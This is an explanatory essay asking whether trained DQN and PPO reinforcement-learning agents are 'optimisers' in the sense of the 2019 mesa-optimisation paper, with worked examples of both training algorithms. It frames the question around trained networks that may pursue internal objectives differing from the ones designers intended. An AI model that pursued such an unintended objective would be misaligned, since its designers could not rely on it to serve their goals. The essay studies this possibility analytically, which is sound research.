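# Are DQN and PPO agents optimisers? How the answer depends on the definition

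## The question, and the definition that raised it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are two of its standard methods. Both train a neural network, a mathematical function whose output for each input depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers have used both to train programs that play video games well.

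Everyone agrees that training a DQN or PPO agent is a form of optimisation, since an algorithm repeatedly changes the network's weights to improve its performance on some numerical measure. They disagree about whether the trained network is itself an optimiser. A network that plays a game well might compare possible moves and pick the ones likely to lead to a high score, or it might only have learned a large number of responses that happen to work. Some writers would call the network an optimiser only if it compares moves, while others think the difference matters little as long as the play is the same. AI safety researchers raised the question in 2019 because a trained network that pursues an objective of its own may not pursue the one its designers intended.

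### A game and its vocabulary

Games are a convenient example because progress in them is easy to measure, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) notes. In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle at the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The *agent* is the program that plays the game. The *state* is the agent's situation at a given moment, which here consists of the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's motion and the remaining bricks. The *actions* are the moves the agent can make, which in Breakout are left, right and stay. The *reward* is the number the game returns after each action, in this case the points just scored.

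Most actions in Breakout bring no immediate reward. A move to the left may matter only because it puts the paddle under a ball that will later hit a brick. The methods therefore work with the *return*, the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a factor gamma for every step of delay. Suppose gamma is 0.9, and going left now leads to 1 point in two steps, 4 points in five steps and nothing after that. The single point then counts for 0.81 (0.9 times 0.9), the 4 points count for about 2.36, and the return is about 3.17. If staying put or going right loses the ball and ends the game, the return from either is zero.

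A *policy* is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. For example, a policy might have the agent always go left when the ball is falling to the left of the paddle, or it might have the agent go left in that state with probability 0.9, stay with probability 0.07 and go right with probability 0.03. A *Q-function* estimates, for each state and action, the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. In the same state, a good Q-function gives about 3.17 for left and about zero for the other two actions.

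DeepMind researchers introduced DQN in 2013 and tested it on Atari games. It trains a neural network to be a Q-function, which takes the screen as input and outputs one number for each action. During training, the program stores what happens as the agent plays, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to bring an action's number closer to the reward that followed plus the network's own discounted estimate of the next state's value. The agent takes the action with the highest number, an operation called argmax, though during training it sometimes tries a random action instead. In the Breakout state, the network outputs roughly 3.17, 0 and 0, and a line of ordinary code picks left.

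OpenAI introduced PPO in 2017. It adjusts the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. After a batch of play, the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. The expectation comes from a second, value-predicting network called the critic, which the finished policy doesn't use during play. The algorithm also limits how far one round of training can profitably move the policy, since a large change based on a small sample of play can wreck a policy that was working. In the Breakout state, a trained PPO network might output 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, which are probabilities of actions rather than amounts of score.

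### The search criterion

The argument over whether networks such as DQN and PPO agents are optimisers began with a narrow definition of "optimiser". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, June 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what a designer or training process has shaped it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but only an optimiser has a goal. The paper defines a system as an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that "score high according to some objective function", where the function is "explicitly represented within the system".

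"Internally" means that the system itself does the searching, not the person who built it. The search space has to contain alternatives, and the paper lists possible outputs, policies, plans and strategies as examples. A learning algorithm qualifies because it searches through possible settings of the weights, and a planning algorithm qualifies because it searches through possible plans. The objective function is a rule that gives each alternative a score. The system only has to look for alternatives that "score high", so one that finds a decent plan and stops there still counts. The definition also sets no minimum for how many alternatives the system must consider, which hardly matters for a chess program but matters a good deal for an agent that has three actions to choose from.

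Readers have had the most trouble with the phrase "explicitly represented". In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (December 2019), Matthew Barnett objected that the definition excludes too much. He took "explicit" to mean that one could easily extract the objective from the system. He thought that even humans mostly don't meet the definition on that reading, although the paper uses them as an example of an optimiser. A commenter on his post asked why an objective encoded in a neural network's connections should not also count as explicit, and the wording of the definition does not settle which reading is right.

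The paper uses a bottle cap as its example of a non-optimiser. A cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for or rank alternatives. The optimiser is the person who designed the cap by looking through possible tools for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues say much the same of neural networks that classify images. Training reduces the networks' error, but in general they don't perform optimisation themselves.

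The bottle cap example rests on a stronger claim, that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure and not on its behaviour. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, explained the paper by imagining a search over programs that play noughts and crosses. The search might first find programs with useful rules of thumb, such as taking the centre square, and eventually find minimax, an algorithm that looks ahead through the possible continuations and picks the best move. The minimax program is an optimiser. But one could also run minimax once for every position, store the answers in a table, and discard the algorithm. A program that only reads the table would play exactly the same moves, but it would not be an optimiser by the search criterion. Anyone applying the definition would therefore have to examine how the two programs work, because watching them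 play could not distinguish them.

In 2021, Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP why the definition refers to a system's internals, even though this makes it hard to check. He wanted to know how likely training is to produce an optimiser, and he thought that question very hard to answer without knowing what an optimiser looks like on the inside. Training selects for behaviour, but it also favours some internal structures over others, such as simpler ones. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent (the usual procedure for adjusting weights) selects mostly on behaviour, so it might be easier to predict how the resulting networks behave than how they work. Hubinger agreed about the selection, but replied that two networks, one with an internal objective and the other with a bundle of heuristics, can behave identically throughout training and still behave differently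 in new situations. He considered behavioural definitions poorly suited to his question, but did not claim that they are wrong.

### Base, mesa and behavioural objectives

The paper also defines four terms. The *base optimiser* is the training process that searches over network weights, and the *base objective* is the criterion it uses to select among networks, which in reinforcement learning is usually expected return. If the trained network is itself an optimiser, it is called a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word chosen as the opposite of "meta" because the second optimiser sits one level below the first. The term refers to the whole trained network, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a little agent inside it. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion the mesa-optimiser uses to select among its options. Programmers do not write this objective. Training selects it because it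 produces good results in training, so it is not guaranteed to match the base objective elsewhere.

The paper uses evolution as an analogy but warns against relying on it too heavily. Evolution is the base optimiser, and it selects organisms for the number of descendants they leave. Human brains are mesa-optimisers with their own objectives, so people who decide not to have children do badly by evolution's standard but may do well by their own. The paper does not count plants as optimisers, because they carry out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand.

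A system's *behavioural objective* is the objective it appears to pursue, judged from its behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues identify it with whatever "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" would recover, an idea they borrow from Leike and colleagues. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, so even a perfect version would need some way to choose among them. When a reader objected that the original wording presented this as a formal definition, Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's five authors, agreed that it was not one.

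Anything has a behavioural objective if trivial ones count. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly satisfies the objective "1 for doing what a bottle cap does, 0 for anything else", but that objective is uninformative. "Risks from Learned Optimization" explicitly assumes that an optimiser will have a more informative behavioural objective, because a search process systematically pushes its output in one direction. It adds that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

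### The exchange of 2019

The authors also published their work as a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, beginning on 31 May 2019. The discussion of DQN and PPO began in the comments under the opening post, *Risks from Learned Optimization: Introduction*. Some time before mid-December 2019, Tom Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, commented there that he was convinced the base objective could differ from the others, but doubted that it was important to separate the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective.

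Everitt's first example was a tree. A tree behaves as if it were maximising the sunlight its leaves catch, and this description helps an observer predict things about the tree whether or not any search goes on inside it. The paper had used plants to make the opposite point. His second example was DQN. He wrote that a fully trained DQN agent behaves as if it were maximising the game's score, although there is "no active search process going on at a given time step", especially once the weights are frozen. If the description "it maximises score" works as well for this agent as for one that searches, he saw no need for two kinds of objective. He also argued that the behavioural description might hold up in unfamiliar conditions, whereas a mesa-objective might not. He did not mean this to be reassuring, because if objectives can emerge in systems that do no internal search, there are more systems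 to worry about.

Mikulik offered a rebuttal, though he said he was not convinced it was correct. He wrote that almost any system fits the description "an agent pursuing an objective" to some extent, and that the description will fail somewhere. The aim is to find conditions under which it fails least, or at least fails predictably. If a system makes decisions using an internal evaluation of some quantity, we know to look for failures where that evaluation becomes decoupled from the rest of the system. If the system only appears to maximise the quantity, we don't know why the description works, so we can't predict when it will stop working. An internal evaluation that guides decisions is a looser requirement than the search in the paper's definition, and it is easier for DQN to meet.

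Mikulik therefore considered DQN a poor example of a system without optimisation. The agent takes an argmax of the Q-function, which he called "rudimentary optimisation". If the learning has gone well, the Q-function also literally represents the agent's objective, because training has fitted it to predict returns. (He said that training regresses it to the returns of whole episodes, which is a simplification because DQN's targets rest partly on the network's own estimates, as described above.) Policy optimisation, the family of methods that includes PPO, rewards networks for scoring well on an objective, but nothing in the method is supposed to make them represent that objective. He suggested comparing the coherence of the preferences that the two kinds of agent reveal through their choices.

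Everitt replied, "I see, maybe PPO would have been a better example", but he did not give up his position. In the same comment he recommended the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it makes no difference whether a tree does the relevant computation or the evolution that produced the tree did it, and he said the same of DQN. Mikulik wrote in a postscript that he was "quite confused about DQN's status" and did not want to suggest any confidence that it is an optimiser. He meant only that one might plausibly call DQN an optimiser without calling PPO one. Later, in the discussion under Barnett's post, he said he was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, so long as people kept the idea that an agent's goals can differ from the reward used to select it.

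The best-known attempt to distinguish DQN from PPO on this question is a few informal comments by Everitt and Mikulik, who both hedged. Still, the comments show where the disagreement lies. Everitt's remark about the single time step concerns the clause about search, and Mikulik's remark about the Q-function concerns the clause about an explicitly represented objective. An agent might satisfy either clause without satisfying the other.

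### What "DQN is an optimiser" can mean

Part of the confusion comes from the name. People use "DQN" to mean the training method, the network it produces, or the agent that plays the game, so "DQN is an optimiser" can mean three different things.

DQN's training algorithm is an optimiser, and so is PPO's. Both search through possible weights and keep changes that improve a numerical measure, and Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers for this reason. Everitt's aside about frozen weights is relevant here because the search continues as long as training does, though it searches over weights rather than moves in the game.

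The sentence is much harder to assess when it refers to the trained network. With its weights frozen, the Breakout network is a function that maps a screen to three numbers. The argmax is applied afterwards and isn't part of the network. To meet the search criterion, the network would have to carry out a search within its layers. Hubinger and colleagues thought this was possible in principle, and mention in a footnote that a DQN agent with a sufficiently expressive network might learn to plan by tree search. Whether a particular network does so depends on its internal computation.

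The sentence can also refer to the network together with the rule that turns its output into an action. Mikulik's argument depends on this reading, because the comparison he pointed to happens in the argmax. The reading fits awkwardly with the paper's vocabulary, since a mesa-optimiser is something that training found, and a programmer wrote the argmax before training began. PPO agents have an action rule as well. It normally draws an action at random according to the network's probabilities, but one can just as easily set a trained PPO agent to take the most probable action every time, and then it too performs an argmax over three numbers. Anyone who calls the DQN agent an optimiser but not this PPO agent has to base the distinction on what the numbers represent.

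## What the DQN and PPO training algorithms optimise

What a network's outputs represent depends largely on how it was trained. DQN trains its network to predict returns, while PPO trains its network to choose actions that lead to high returns. Both algorithms make many small changes to the weights, and the difference is visible in a single change from each.

### One DQN update

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) tested the original DQN algorithm on seven Atari games, including Breakout. The algorithm records each step of play (the state, action, reward and next state) in a *replay memory*, which covered the latest one million frames in these experiments. For each update, it draws 32 of these records at random.

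The random draw matters because consecutive frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order would repeat almost the same example many times. The agent's behaviour also affects its training data. If it mostly moves left, new records come mostly from the left of the screen, and a change in behaviour can abruptly change the data. Mixing old and new records makes that change more gradual.

For each record, the algorithm computes a target:

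target = r + gamma × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the network's highest estimate for any action a′ in that state. The formula follows from the definition of the return. If the estimates for the next state are correct, the target equals the immediate reward plus the discounted return from playing as well as possible afterwards. The algorithm then measures the squared error, (target − Q(s, a))², and changes the weights to reduce it.

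Suppose the reward is 1, gamma is 0.99, the highest estimate for any action in the next state is 2, and the network's current estimate for the action taken is 2.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98. The estimate is 0.48 too low, so the algorithm adjusts the weights to bring it closer to 2.98. The adjustment is small because the same weights also produce the estimates for every other state. If the action ends the game, the target is just the reward, because there is no next state.

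The target uses whichever next action has the highest value according to the network, even if the agent did something else. The algorithm can therefore learn from random moves and from records produced by older versions of the network. In the 2013 experiments, the share of the agent's moves that were random fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.

The target of 2.98 depends on the network's own estimate of 2, so it may change when the weights do. The main formula in the 2013 paper computes the target with the previous iteration's weights, although the paper's pseudocode uses the current ones. DeepMind's 2015 version of DQN deals with this problem by computing targets with a second copy of the network, called the *target network*. The algorithm updates this copy only at intervals, so the targets stay fixed between those updates.

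During training, Mnih and colleagues also replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, which changed what their agents learned to predict. They did this so that the same settings would work for games with very different scoring, and acknowledged that it could hurt performance because the agent can't tell large rewards from small ones. In the Breakout example, the 4-point brick would count as 1 point, and the return from going left would be about 1.40 instead of 3.17. Everitt's description of a trained DQN agent as maximising the game's score is therefore only roughly true of the reward these agents trained on.

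### One PPO update

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes PPO as alternating between collecting data from play and using that data to improve the policy. Several copies of the current policy first play for a set number of steps, which may cover whole episodes (complete games) or only parts of them.

PPO's algorithm then estimates the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. The simplest estimate is the reward plus the critic's discounted value for the next state, minus its value for the current state. With the same numbers as before, this is 1 + 0.99 × 2 − 2.5, or 0.48. DQN's algorithm treats the 0.48 as an error in the network's prediction and raises the prediction. PPO's algorithm corrects the critic in a similar way, but it also uses the 0.48 to make the action more likely.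 In practice, PPO's algorithm usually combines this estimate with the corresponding differences from later steps, giving less weight to those further away.

Next comes the *probability ratio*, which is the action's probability under the policy being adjusted divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. If the probability has gone from 0.50 to 0.65, the ratio is 1.3. Multiplying the ratio by the advantage gives a simple measure of improvement, because it goes up when good actions become more likely and bad ones less likely. PPO limits how much a sample can add to this measure:

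min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The clip operation replaces a ratio outside the allowed range with the nearest end of the range. Suppose the ratio is 1.3, the advantage is 2 and ε is 0.2. The product is 2.6 without clipping and 2.4 with the ratio clipped to 1.2, and the formula uses the smaller of the two. Making the action even more likely would leave the result at 2.4, so the gradient from this sample is zero.

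The limit does not stop the algorithm from correcting a change in the wrong direction. If the same action had an advantage of −2, the two products would be −2.6 and −2.4, and the formula would take the smaller, −2.6. The sample would still push the action's probability down, as it should, because a bad action has become more likely. The algorithm averages the formula over the batch and makes several passes through the data. It then discards the data and collects more by playing with the updated policy.

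Clipping doesn't guarantee that ratios stay within the range. The same weights determine the ratios for all samples, so updates from other samples can still move this ratio past 1.2. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) accordingly describes clipping as removing an incentive to move away from the old policy. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an approximation to a firm limit on how far the policy may move.

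On each batch, PPO maximises a *surrogate objective*, so called because it stands in for the return. It is a good substitute only near the policy that collected the data. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. When they removed the clipping without adding another limit, the average was −0.39, which is worse than random, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

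### Predicting return and obtaining it

DQN training selects networks for accurate predictions, which don't always lead to the best choices. Suppose the true returns for left and right are 2.0 and 1.9. A network that estimates 1.9 and 2.0 has small errors but picks the wrong action. Another that estimates 12.0 and 11.9 overestimates both returns by 10 but picks the right action. Measured against the true returns, DQN's squared error is much lower for the first network, although an agent using the second would score higher.

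PPO's surrogate objective favours policy changes that make actions with positive estimated advantages more likely. It contains no correct answer for the policy to match, and the policy network's outputs don't have to approximate returns. Training shapes these outputs only through the actions they produce.

The contrast between DQN and PPO is less sharp in practice. Better predictions usually help a DQN agent play better, and PPO also trains a predictor, the critic. Programmers sometimes let the policy and the critic share layers. The algorithm then maximises the surrogate minus the critic's prediction error, so training selects the shared layers for both choosing actions and predicting. Schulman and colleagues also allow PPO's objective to include a bonus, separate from return, that rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied.

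Hubinger and colleagues treat expected return as the usual base objective. It is a fair description of what the designers want and of what training usually improves, but when the algorithms change the weights, DQN computes a prediction error and PPO computes a surrogate objective. Someone who finds that a trained agent's apparent objective differs from the base objective therefore has to say whether "base objective" means expected return or the function the algorithm computes. Some of the difference may come from the training algorithm, so the difference alone doesn't show that the agent has an objective of its own.

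### Whether the training algorithms are optimisers

DQN's and PPO's training algorithms meet the search criterion only if "search" covers what gradient descent does. Gradient descent keeps one set of weights and repeatedly calculates and makes the small change that would improve the objective fastest, rather than listing many networks and comparing their scores. The objective is easier to identify because a programmer wrote the loss function into the training code.

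Commenters in a later online discussion about GPT-4 disagreed about whether gradient descent meets the definition. GPT-4 is a language model that will work towards almost any objective a user gives it. One commenter thought this flexibility couldn't disqualify GPT-4, because gradient descent is just as flexible. It minimises whatever function a programmer passes to it, and Hubinger and colleagues clearly count it as an optimiser.

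Another commenter replied that gradient descent in this general sense isn't an optimiser under the definition, because it takes both the thing to improve and the objective as inputs. It becomes one when someone fixes the objective, as happens in any real training run. On this view, GPT-4 isn't a mesa-optimiser, because it has no objective that stays the same across prompts.

The reply addresses the worry that the objective comes from outside, because the definition requires a system to represent an objective but not to have invented it. Gradient descent together with a particular loss function can therefore qualify. But the commenter also assumed that the objective stays fixed for the whole run. That is normally true when a network learns to classify labelled images, but not quite true of DQN, whose targets move as the network changes, or of PPO, which builds a new surrogate objective from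 each batch of play. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes each round of PPO as data collection followed by an "inner optimization loop", and only the inner loop has a fixed objective.

The procedure for building the next objective stays the same, so the whole run might still amount to optimising a single underlying function. Mathematicians can check this for simple versions of DQN and PPO.

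### Why DQN's updates don't follow a single function

Mnih and colleagues describe DQN's training as minimising a sequence of loss functions that changes at every iteration. When the algorithm calculates how to change the weights, it treats the target as a constant, even though changing the weights may also change the target. In the worked example, suppose a weight change raises the current estimate from 2.5 to 2.6 and the best estimate for the next state from 2 to 2.2. The target rises to about 3.18, so the error grows from 0.48 to about 0.58, even though the estimate moved towards the old target.

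This shows that the update isn't the gradient of the full squared error. It might still be the gradient of some other function, and there is a test for that. For any smooth function of two weights, the rate at which the slope along the first weight changes as the second weight increases must equal the rate at which the slope along the second changes as the first increases. An update rule that fails this test isn't the gradient of any smooth function.

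A game with two states is enough to show that the update can fail to be the gradient of any function. Each state has one action, and the game goes from the first state to the second and then ends. The program stores a value for each state, v1 and v2, and the rewards are r1 and r2. The update changes v1 in proportion to r1 + gamma × v2 − v1, and v2 in proportion to r2 − v2. Raising v2 by 1 changes the first expression by gamma, but raising v1 has no effect on the second. If the update were a gradient, these two effects would be equal.

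In this game, repeated small updates still bring v2 to r2 and v1 to r1 + gamma × r2, which are the correct returns. An update rule can therefore reliably reach the right answer without following the gradient of any function.

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) also notes that the basic update in temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that learn from their own later estimates, isn't generally a gradient. It still converges under standard conditions if the estimates are weighted sums of fixed features and the data come from the policy being evaluated. These guarantees don't extend to neural networks in general, and training can diverge, with estimates that grow without limit or never settle.

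Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, found an exception that does cover neural networks. He proved that the method is a form of gradient descent if the policy is reversible, which roughly means that the agent goes from any state to another as often as it goes back. Breakout doesn't meet this condition, because the ball removes bricks and never puts them back. The theorem also applies only to evaluating a fixed policy, whereas DQN's targets use the action with the highest estimated value, which can change as the estimates change.

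DQN's training algorithm can still count as an optimiser under the search criterion, which doesn't require gradients. While the target network stays fixed, the algorithm reduces a well-defined error on the stored data. That error changes each time the target network is updated, and the tiny game shows that reducing the successive errors need not amount to descent on a single function.

### The missing discount in policy gradients

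PPO is a policy gradient method. Nota and Thomas showed that a common form of the update these methods use need not be the gradient of the return, or of any other function, because of how it handles the discount factor.

An action at step 50 can only affect rewards from step 50 onwards, so its effect on the return from the start of the game is multiplied by gamma at least 50 times. With gamma at 0.99, 50 multiplications give a factor of about 0.61. The correct gradient of the discounted return scales each action's contribution by the discount for its step. Most implementations omit this factor, which gives early and late actions equal weight, but they still discount the rewards that follow each action.

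Nota and Thomas applied the test of slopes to a game with two decisions. In the first state, one action leads to a second state and the other earns nothing. In the second state, one action earns 1 point and the other earns nothing. Each state has its own weight, which controls the choice made there. The update for the first weight includes a factor of gamma because the point is earned one step later, but the update for the second weight doesn't because the algorithm omits that factor. The two rates in the test therefore differ whenever gamma is below 1.

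They also built a game in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. A single weight sets the probability of choosing action A over action B in every state. In the first state, A earns 1 and B loses 1. In the second, A loses 2 but leads to a gain of 100, while B earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. Always choosing A is best and earns 99 in total.

Nota and Thomas set gamma to zero, so each action gets credit only for its immediate reward. The correct gradient then considers only the first state, where A's immediate reward is 2 higher than B's, so it favours A. The common update also includes the second state, where B's immediate reward is 4 higher than A's. Because this difference is larger, the policy approaches always choosing B, which loses 99. Nota and Thomas chose zero for simplicity and say that similar examples exist for values such as 0.99 if the game is long enough.

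The result does not hold in every game. In games lasting a single step, for example, leaving out the factor makes no difference. The version of Nota and Thomas's paper revised in October 2026 therefore says only that the common update "need not equal the gradient of any function", whereas *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) says without qualification that it is not the gradient of any objective. Nota and Thomas also point out that an update can improve an objective without being its gradient.

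The theorem concerns the idealised update, as the policy and its data change together. It doesn't apply within a PPO batch, because once the program has collected the data and estimated the advantages, the surrogate is an ordinary function with a gradient. Nota and Thomas checked the eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library, and found that all of them, including PPO, omit the factor. They say these methods work well in practice and that the reason is still an open question.

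### How closely PPO follows the reward

A surrogate with a proper gradient could still be a poor guide to the return. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured this for PPO and for trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the more complicated method that PPO was designed to replace. They trained small networks to control a humanoid, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper in simulation. Each update used 2,048 steps of play, which is typical.

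The paper first tests whether the updates point in the right direction. On the humanoid task, it compares gradient estimates from ordinary batches of about 2,000 steps with a "true" gradient estimated from ten million steps. The ordinary estimates matched the true gradient poorly, and the match got worse as training went on. Sometimes the correlation was zero or even negative. The agents kept improving anyway, so even a weak signal was evidently useful over many updates.

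On the walker task, the critic fitted its training targets well, but its predictions differed from the actual returns by about 50%. Those targets, like DQN's, depend partly on the network's own earlier estimates, so fitting them well doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Even so, agents trained with a critic earned almost ten times as much reward as those trained without one.

Ilyas and colleagues took policies from different points in training, moved their weights in the direction of the next update, and measured both the surrogate and the true reward along the way, using a million steps of play to measure the reward at each point. Early in training, the surrogate and the reward rose together. Later, changes that raised the surrogate often lowered the reward. Calculating the update from far more data largely fixed this for TRPO, but PPO's steps still consistently led to lower reward, so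 noise in small batches can't fully explain the problem in PPO.

These measurements are evidence against the idea that each PPO update moves towards higher return. The agents still improved over full training runs, though Ilyas and colleagues couldn't fully explain why. The experiments covered only three tasks and networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the mismatch could differ in size for Atari agents or larger models.

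## How the trained networks choose actions, and whether that is search

After training, the agent no longer uses the replay memory, the targets or the surrogate objective. It consists of a network with fixed weights and a short piece of code that turns the network's output into an action. Any search the agent does must happen between receiving an observation and acting on it.

### One decision by each agent

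Before a DQN agent's network runs, ordinary code converts the last four frames to greyscale, shrinks them and crops them to 84 by 84 pixels. The network needs several frames because a single one wouldn't show which way the ball is moving. In the network that Mnih and colleagues used, two layers of filters detect patterns in the frames, and a third layer condenses the patterns into 256 numbers. The output layer then computes each action's Q-value as a weighted sum of those 256 numbers plus a constant, with different weights for each action. One run through all the layers is called a *forward pass*.

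The code then finds the largest Q-value and returns its position in the list. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the choice this way. The games in the 2013 experiments had only 4 to 18 valid actions (Breakout's fourth, which the three-action example leaves out, launches the ball). The agent usually repeats its action for four frames, then chooses again from the new screen. When Mnih and colleagues tested their trained agents, they had the code pick a random action 5% of the time, so even those agents didn't always take the action with the largest Q-value.

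A PPO network for Atari also outputs one number per action, but a formula called *softmax* turns these numbers into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results. The code then draws a random number between 0 and 1. In the Breakout state with probabilities of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, a draw below 0.9 means left, a draw between 0.9 and 0.97 means stay, and anything higher means right. The agent therefore goes right about three times in a hundred in this state, although the network gives that action the lowest probability.

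Robots need a different output, because a motor can apply any force within a range. In the simulated robotics tasks of Schulman and colleagues, the PPO network outputs the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the code draws the action from that distribution. If the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the robot might apply a force of 0.41. For their running humanoids, they lowered the standard deviation on a fixed schedule, from about 0.50 to about 0.20, instead of learning it. The network never lists possible forces or scores them separately. A programmer can remove the randomness by using the mean as the action, which also involves no comparison between forces.

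Neither kind of PPO decision uses the critic. The critic gives values to states rather than actions, so an agent choosing actions with it would first have to predict which state each action leads to.

### Whether DQN's argmax is a search

DQN's argmax fits the search part of the 2019 definition well. Hubinger and colleagues allow the search space to consist of possible outputs. A game-playing agent's outputs are its actions, and the DQN agent compares a score for each one.

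The definition sets no minimum number of options, so choosing among three given options can count as search, even though people wouldn't normally call it that. Any minimum would be arbitrary, since the same code would work for 18,000 actions.

It seems more important that all the scores come from a single forward pass. Most of the computation produces the 256 numbers that describe the screen, and these are the same whichever action the agent takes. Only the last weighted sum is specific to going left or going right. The agent doesn't try out a move, look at the result and then decide which move to examine next.

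However, the same choice can come from a calculation that looks much more like a search. Some Q-networks before DQN took the screen and one action as input and returned a single value, so choosing among 18 actions meant running the network 18 times and keeping the action with the highest value. Mnih and colleagues gave DQN one output per action so that a single pass would score them all. If both networks had learned the same Q-function, the agent would compare the same actions using the same scores, and it would be strange to call only the slower method a search. A search also doesn't require the scores to affect which action the agent examines next. Someone who tries every combination on a lock in order is searching, even though no failed attempt changes which combination they try next.

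A more serious problem with calling DQN a *mesa*-optimiser is that the argmax is outside the trained network. A programmer could move it inside by adding a final layer that outputs only the best action, but training still wouldn't have produced it.

Suppose one noughts-and-crosses table stores the best move for every position, and another stores a score for every possible move in each position. A program with the first table looks up its move, while a program with the second compares the scores for the current position and plays the highest-scoring move. Both play identically, and the comparison adds little because nearly all the work went into filling in the tables. Yet if taking an argmax is enough to count as search, only the second program searches.

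Barnett made a similar point about a simple network trained to play a game with keys and chests. He argued that the only selection in such a network happens when the code takes the maximum over the output layer. Everything before that could be a rule of thumb, such as following the wall until a key comes into view and then moving towards it. He suspected that human brains work in much the same way, considering three or four alternatives at most and relying mostly on heuristics. A commenter replied that the selection stage continually trains the heuristics, so it may matter more than its small share of the work suggests. This is partly true of DQN during training, because the training target includes the highest Q-value for the next state, but it stops being true once the weights are frozen.

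### The same argument applied to image classifiers

If taking the highest of several outputs is a search, then image classifiers search too. A classifier that recognises 1,000 kinds of object scores each label, and a line of code returns the label with the highest score. It chooses from a much longer list than any Atari agent does, yet Hubinger and colleagues don't generally count image classifiers as optimisers.

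Classification can be treated as a DQN problem, and *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it as an example of a problem with discrete actions. Each label is an action, with a reward of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. The network learns to predict the reward for every label, and the code picks the label with the highest prediction. The episode ends after one step, so DQN's target is just the reward. Classification differs from DQN's usual problems mainly in the training data, because someone who knows the correct label knows the reward for every possible answer, while a DQN agent only finds out what followed the action it took.

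Someone who counts DQN's argmax as a search could consistently accept that classifiers, together with the code that picks the label, are also optimisers. But the category would then include almost any network that outputs scores for a fixed list of options. Many of these networks, such as spam filters, are not what people worried about agents with goals of their own had in mind.

Finding the largest of 18 Q-values is no more a search than finding the largest of a classifier's 1,000 scores, even though Q-values predict future reward and a classifier's scores only estimate whether a label is correct. That difference is in what the scores represent, so it matters to the definition's clause about the objective.

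One could instead require that the system be able to find better options by working longer. A chess program with more time can look further ahead. More time doesn't help a DQN agent that has already compared all its Q-values, nor does it help a classifier. This requirement excludes both and fits the everyday meaning of "search" better, but it is not in the 2019 definition. Read literally, the search part of that definition includes both DQN agents and classifiers.

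### From Q-values to probabilities

Under some conditions, PPO's probabilities and DQN's Q-values can each be calculated from the other, apart from a constant. The main condition is *entropy regularisation*, which means training the agent to maximise its return plus a bonus for acting randomly. Entropy measures this randomness, and is zero if one action has a probability of 1 and highest if all actions are equally likely. The temperature, τ, sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth.

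Consider a single decision in which the Q-values are known. The best policy chooses the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ Σ π(a) log π(a)

The first term is the expected return and the second is the entropy bonus. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, find the solution by starting from a guess and showing that nothing beats it. In its simplest form, the guess is the softmax of the Q-values divided by the temperature:

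p(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(a)/τ)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = τ log p(a) + τ log Z. Putting this into the first formula turns it into

τ log Z − τ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a))

The policy does not affect Z, so it can only change the second term. The sum in that term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much π differs from p. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals p, so the best policy is p.

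Suppose the Q-values are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and the temperature is 0.1. Dividing by the temperature gives 10, 9 and 2, and the exponentials are about 22,026, 8,103 and 7. Dividing each exponential by their total gives probabilities of about 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0002. The first action has both the highest Q-value and the highest probability, so an argmax over either list picks it. Sampling from these probabilities gives an expected return about 0.027 lower than always taking the first action, but adds an entropy bonus of about 0.058.

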